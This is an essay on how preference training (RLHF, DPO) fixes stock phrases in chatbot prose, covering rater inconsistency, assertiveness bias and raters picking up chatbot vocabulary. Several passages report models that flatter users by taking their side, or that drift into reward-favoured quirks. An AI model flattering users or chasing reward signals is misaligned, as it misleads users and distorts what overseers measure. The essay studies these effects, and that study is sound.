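A reward model learns only from the gap between two answers' scores, so whatever it adds for a phrase that both answers contain cancels out. With DPO, the cancellation is exact if the phrase opens both answers. The probability of an answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. When two answers open identically, the first factor is the same for both and cancels out, so training on the pair doesn't directly make that opening more or less likely.

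The penalty for straying from the reference model makes a stock phrase even harder to remove, because the next round's reference model already uses it. Suppose 99.9% of answers contain the phrase, raters would choose an answer without it over one with it 55% of the time, and the reward model has somehow learned that preference correctly. With β at 0.1, the amplification formula predicts that the phrase would still appear in 99.3% of answers after training. The same preference would cut a phrase that starts in 50% of answers to about 12%.

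A phrase that everyone now dislikes may survive many rounds of comparisons. Raters may have liked it at first, or it may have come from a few demonstrations or another company's chatbot. Whatever its origin, once the phrase is in every answer, raters can't choose an answer without it, so their dislike of it no longer affects the training.

Real models probably never reach complete fixation, because a language model always gives other wordings some probability and training for another purpose can accidentally make a phrase rarer. A phrase may also be fixed for one kind of question and absent from others. For example, ChatGPT could have opened every refusal with "as a language model" while seldom using the phrase in recipes. Mentions of goblins were never close to fixation, since most answers didn't include them and a rater who was tired of them could usually have picked an answer without one.

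Comparing answers from different companies' models, as the arena does, would help, but less so when developers copy each other. If a second company trained its chatbot on the first one's answers, both chatbots may open with the same disclaimer, and voters again have no answer without it.

A developer who has noticed the phrase can remove it from the demonstrations, as Tunstall and colleagues did, or ban it in the prompt, as OpenAI did with goblins. The developer could also delete it from one answer in some of the pairs before raters see them. Researchers could use such edits to test the argument by starting with a model that opens every answer with the same phrase, then training one copy on ordinary comparisons of its answers and another on comparisons that include some edited pairs. If the argument is right, only the second copy should learn whether raters want the phrase. A few edits might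 be enough, since a small number of added pairs changed a reward model's scores for bold type in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

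## What a choice between two answers cannot measure

Deleting a phrase from one of two answers lets raters vote against the phrase, but they may not do so. Each rater sees it once, perhaps in an answer they have no real opinion about or no time to check. Chatbots may also have already influenced their idea of good writing. A better reward model can't recover a preference that doesn't show up in the raters' choices.

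### Reading a phrase for the hundredth time

In 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon argued that chatbot prose is good but becomes irritating through repetition. A reader of Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, similarly argued that if someone cloned the best human writer a billion times, everyone would soon tire of that writer's quirks. The reader had loved how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro explained things, but after a week was tired of the phrase "imagine a football field".

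Other users describe the same change. Willison quotes Thane Ruthenis, who enjoyed some summaries by the research tool Deep Research until Ruthenis's "slop-recognition function" adjusted. In *AI #176 Part 1* (July 2026), Mowshowitz mentioned someone who admired the first story by Anthropic's Claude Fable and then noticed that it kept writing similar ones. Mowshowitz replied that most human authors do too, though few readers get a new story from the same author every evening.

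Each chatbot has a recognisable voice. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A linguist who compared ChatGPT's essays with human ones wrote in Scientific American that this meant comparing one voice with many.

None of this measures how much of the annoyance comes from repetition, and critics of the argument point to faults visible in a single reading. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, had people mark passages of "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI writing. These judgements were partly subjective but correlated with qualities such as coherence and relevance, which don't depend on whether the reader has seen similar texts.

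In Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, Scott Alexander offers the line "Her lips were the whispering echo of a granite conundrum". He says it sounds literary for half a second, until the reader realises it means nothing. He suspects that raters with little training rewarded gimmicks like this one, which irritate people who have seen many of them. If so, the fault was there from the start, and repetition helped people notice it. Lambert's explanation for mediocre AI writing, in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, is that no company will sacrifice ability in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose.

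Both sides may be right about different phrases. "Imagine a football field" is a helpful comparison the first time a reader sees it, but denying something nobody said, as in the sentence about Messi's World Cup title, is a fault in any answer.

### Why adding up choices doesn't help

Comparing two answers can't detect that a phrase is repeated too often across many answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions from one user and writes "imagine a football field" in every answer. The phrase improves the first answer by 0.2 points, and each later use adds 0.02 points less than the one before, so the eleventh adds nothing and the rest annoy the user. Each rater sees the phrase only once, so the reward model learns that it adds 0.2 points.

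| Answers with the phrase, out of 100 | Total by the reward model | Total for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 10 | −14.5 |
| 100 | 20 | −79 |

No score for the phrase would make the reward model's total highest at ten uses, which is about what this user would like. The total is the score multiplied by the number of uses, so it is highest at 100 uses if the score is positive and at zero if the score is negative. If the raters grew tired of the phrase, the score would turn negative and the chatbot would stop using the phrase even where people enjoy it.

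The penalty for straying from the reference model can keep the phrase at an intermediate rate, but that rate doesn't depend on how much repetition a user will tolerate. A reward model can also score the phrase differently for different questions, which might confine it to answers about large areas, but someone who asks about large areas every day would still tire of it.

Optimisation makes this kind of repetition likely. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that full optimisation would make a chatbot use one of two synonyms nearly every time, even when people hardly care which it uses.

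Raters might be able to judge sets of answers instead. Some training methods already reward sets, though with automatic scores. *Poly-EPO* (2026) uses set reinforcement learning, in which several answers to a prompt share one reward for how they do as a group. *SetPO* (2026) gives each answer a bonus for what it adds to its group's variety. Both methods are meant to make a model's reasoning more varied, and both draw each group from a single prompt. If the bonus covered wording and each group had eight answers, a chatbot could satisfy it by rotating through the same eight openings for every question. Users would then see each opening much less often than if it began every answer, but still in one answer out of eight.

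A set of answers that resembled what a user reads in a week would cover many different questions. A rater might read 20 answers of 150 words from each of two models, or 6,000 words in total, to make a single choice. The choice would reflect repetition, but it wouldn't show which phrase had annoyed the rater.

The program in *Antislop* (2025) compares a model's output with human writing, lists the patterns that the model overuses, and builds preference pairs from the list without the cost of human raters. Training on these pairs with a purpose-built method suppressed the patterns better than DPO did, with negligible measured loss of quality. Preference pairs can therefore teach a model how often to use a pattern, provided that the patterns are counted first and the counts determine which answer is preferred.

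Counts also need some judgement, because repeating a technical term may be justified. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose two measures for any pattern: the share of answers that contain it, and the share of answers in which a person judges it unnecessary or inappropriate. Only the second measure requires a reader, but both require more than a single pair of answers.

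### Raters who change their minds

A preference comparison also assumes that the rater has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that raters often have none. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and that the same person may answer quite differently a few months later.

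Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PRISM, whose participants scored answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored. In 136 of these, or about 20%, the scores were at least 15 points apart. One participant typed "Hello" on three occasions, got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

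In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. In 25 of these, the researchers judged that the participant had no real preference. In another 14, they thought the participant had formed an opinion on the spot and might weigh things differently next time. For example, one participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points once and 54 another time. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the participant had in mind.

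PRISM's participants scored several models' opening answers side by side, which may also explain some of these cases. The same plain greeting may deserve 100 beside three bad replies and much less beside three charming ones, so the participants' judgments may have been more consistent than their scores.

The researchers' second collection, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. One person gave 100 points to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and zero to a reworded request for the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of the prompts.

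That figure shows that the choice of raters matters, but not which majority was right. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower for harm on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency is a bias that won't average out. The gap could partly be an effect of the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

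All of these data are scores for one item at a time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier than scoring one, especially when one answer is clearly better. But when two answers differ only in a stock phrase, a rater has almost no basis for choosing.

The effect of undecided raters depends on how they choose. If they choose at random, they only move the result closer to an even split. When a fifth of the choices are random, a 60% preference among the rest shows up as 58%. But if 90 raters in 100 judge two answers by their content and split evenly, while the other ten have no opinion and pick whichever opens with "It is important to note", the answer with that phrase is chosen 55 times in 100. Optimisation can turn that small advantage into a habit, although no rater had a considered preference for the phrase.

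Developers can reduce this problem by letting raters declare a tie, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. They can also show some raters the same pair twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a few repeated items would give a developer some idea of how far to trust the raters' other choices.

### Sounding right and being right

Raters can hold a firm and stable opinion for a bad reason. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident answers seem more accurate than they are. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Paid participants then marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error.

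The participants missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in the models' ordinary answers, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

More assertive answers tended to get higher ratings for overall quality from other participants, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that either could cause the other, since good answers may also seem more assertive. Their own checks are not a neutral standard, because they knew what they were testing.

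The list of errors in this experiment included repetition, but only within a single answer, and participants underestimated even that in assertive and complex answers. A confident stock phrase may therefore make an answer seem more accurate while being less noticeable itself. The same bias should count against "As a language model" whenever it introduces a hedge, so the phrase must have had some other advantage with OpenAI's raters, such as the honesty that Agarwal described.

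Assertiveness and quality don't have to rise together. Hosking and colleagues found that Command 52B, from the AI company Cohere, was less assertive than Meta's Llama 2 at the same quality rating. (Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.) They also suggest using a selected group of trained raters. That should help with facts the raters know or have time to look up, but it is expensive for the wide range of questions people ask a chatbot.

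Wu and colleagues review two newer studies that separate a pleasing manner from a good answer. Cheng and others reported three experiments in *Science* in 2026, in which 2,405 participants received advice about conflicts with other people. Advice that took the participants' side made them surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer and found that their error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. A developer who asked people which assistant they liked and ran the standard tests could miss both problems.

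### When raters pick up a chatbot's words

Raters also read, listen and talk outside work, and chatbots now influence what they hear there. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; revised July 2026) searched 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted talk for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. Because the talk was unscripted, speakers could not paste in a chatbot's sentences. To estimate how often people would have said a word without ChatGPT, the researchers combined the frequencies of other words that had followed a similar trend before its release.

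Between 13 and 18 months after the release, people on science and technology podcasts said "delve" about 44% more often than this estimate. The increase was about 30% in business and education podcasts, and sports podcasts had no increase. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot could cause such a change. The participants played 12 rounds of a game in which they had to find a picture that a chatbot described. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each participant. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything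 odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

The last part of the experiment comes closest to a rater's task. When participants had to choose one of the two words to label a picture, they chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time. If raters chose between otherwise equal answers in the same way, the amplification formula with β at 0.1 would raise the share of answers containing the preferred word from 5% to about 92%. But raters have far more than one word to consider in real answers, and the participants had formed this preference only a few minutes earlier. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would last until the next working day and affect a choice between whole answers.

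People can also come to dislike a chatbot's words. By the spring of 2026, podcast speakers were saying "delve" 15% less often in science and technology, and 35% less often in a sample across all topics, than estimated for a world without ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues think that people began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. Mezeklieva (2026) studies this kind of avoidance in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*. OpenAI's later models also use "delve" less than human writers do. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less mockery, have stayed more common in speech.

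The writer Craig Mod thought of "load-bearing", a phrase Claude uses often, while writing a blog post. He put it in quotation marks and called it a "Claude-ism", but he couldn't find a phrase that fitted better.

The decline of "delve" is the best reason to think that new comparisons can correct a habit, because raters who are tired of a word can choose answers without it. But people have to notice a word before they can turn against it, and almost nobody in the experiment did. Developers also reuse old comparisons, and those collected in 2022 reflect what raters liked then.

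A taste that someone picked up from a chatbot is still a real taste, just as it would be if it came from a favourite novelist. But a developer can no longer use it as an independent check. If raters like "showcase" because earlier models used it, their approval partly reflects how widely those models spread its use.

### Writing the voice down

A developer can instead describe the voice it wants. In character training, the developer writes down a personality and trains the model to fit it, often with an AI judge that compares answers with the description. Anthropic's constitution for Claude works partly this way. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which it calls its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

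OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. It also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully follow the new version and says it is exploring new ways to train them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters reporting.

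A written description helps most with the problem of unstable judgements. Its writers can spend weeks arguing over a sentence before they publish it, and the wording then stays the same from day to day. Judgements may still vary when people apply it, since two judges can disagree about whether an answer shows "care". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

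The description also helps somewhat with changing tastes. A company can keep its standard when fashions change, or revise it openly, instead of following whatever raters like that year. But the people who write the description use chatbots too, and may use "load-bearing" without noticing that they picked it up from one.

Describing the model's voice in a written document does little to reduce confident mistakes. Even if the document includes a rule about honesty, whoever scores the answers still has to know whether a confident claim is true. Using an AI judge doesn't solve this problem, because the judge may have its own biases about style, as GPT-4 Turbo did in the MultiPref data.

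Repetition is the hardest of the four problems to prevent with a written description, because thousands of different wordings can fit the same personality. If one of them scores slightly higher, optimisation will favour it. This is how OpenAI's reward for a nerdy personality led its model to keep mentioning goblins. The less written guidance there is on style, the more the reward determines the wording.

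Unlike a collection of choices, the description could forbid the habit directly. OpenAI could add a line telling its models not to rely on favourite phrases across conversations. But a person or model judging one answer at a time can't tell whether that answer breaks the rule.
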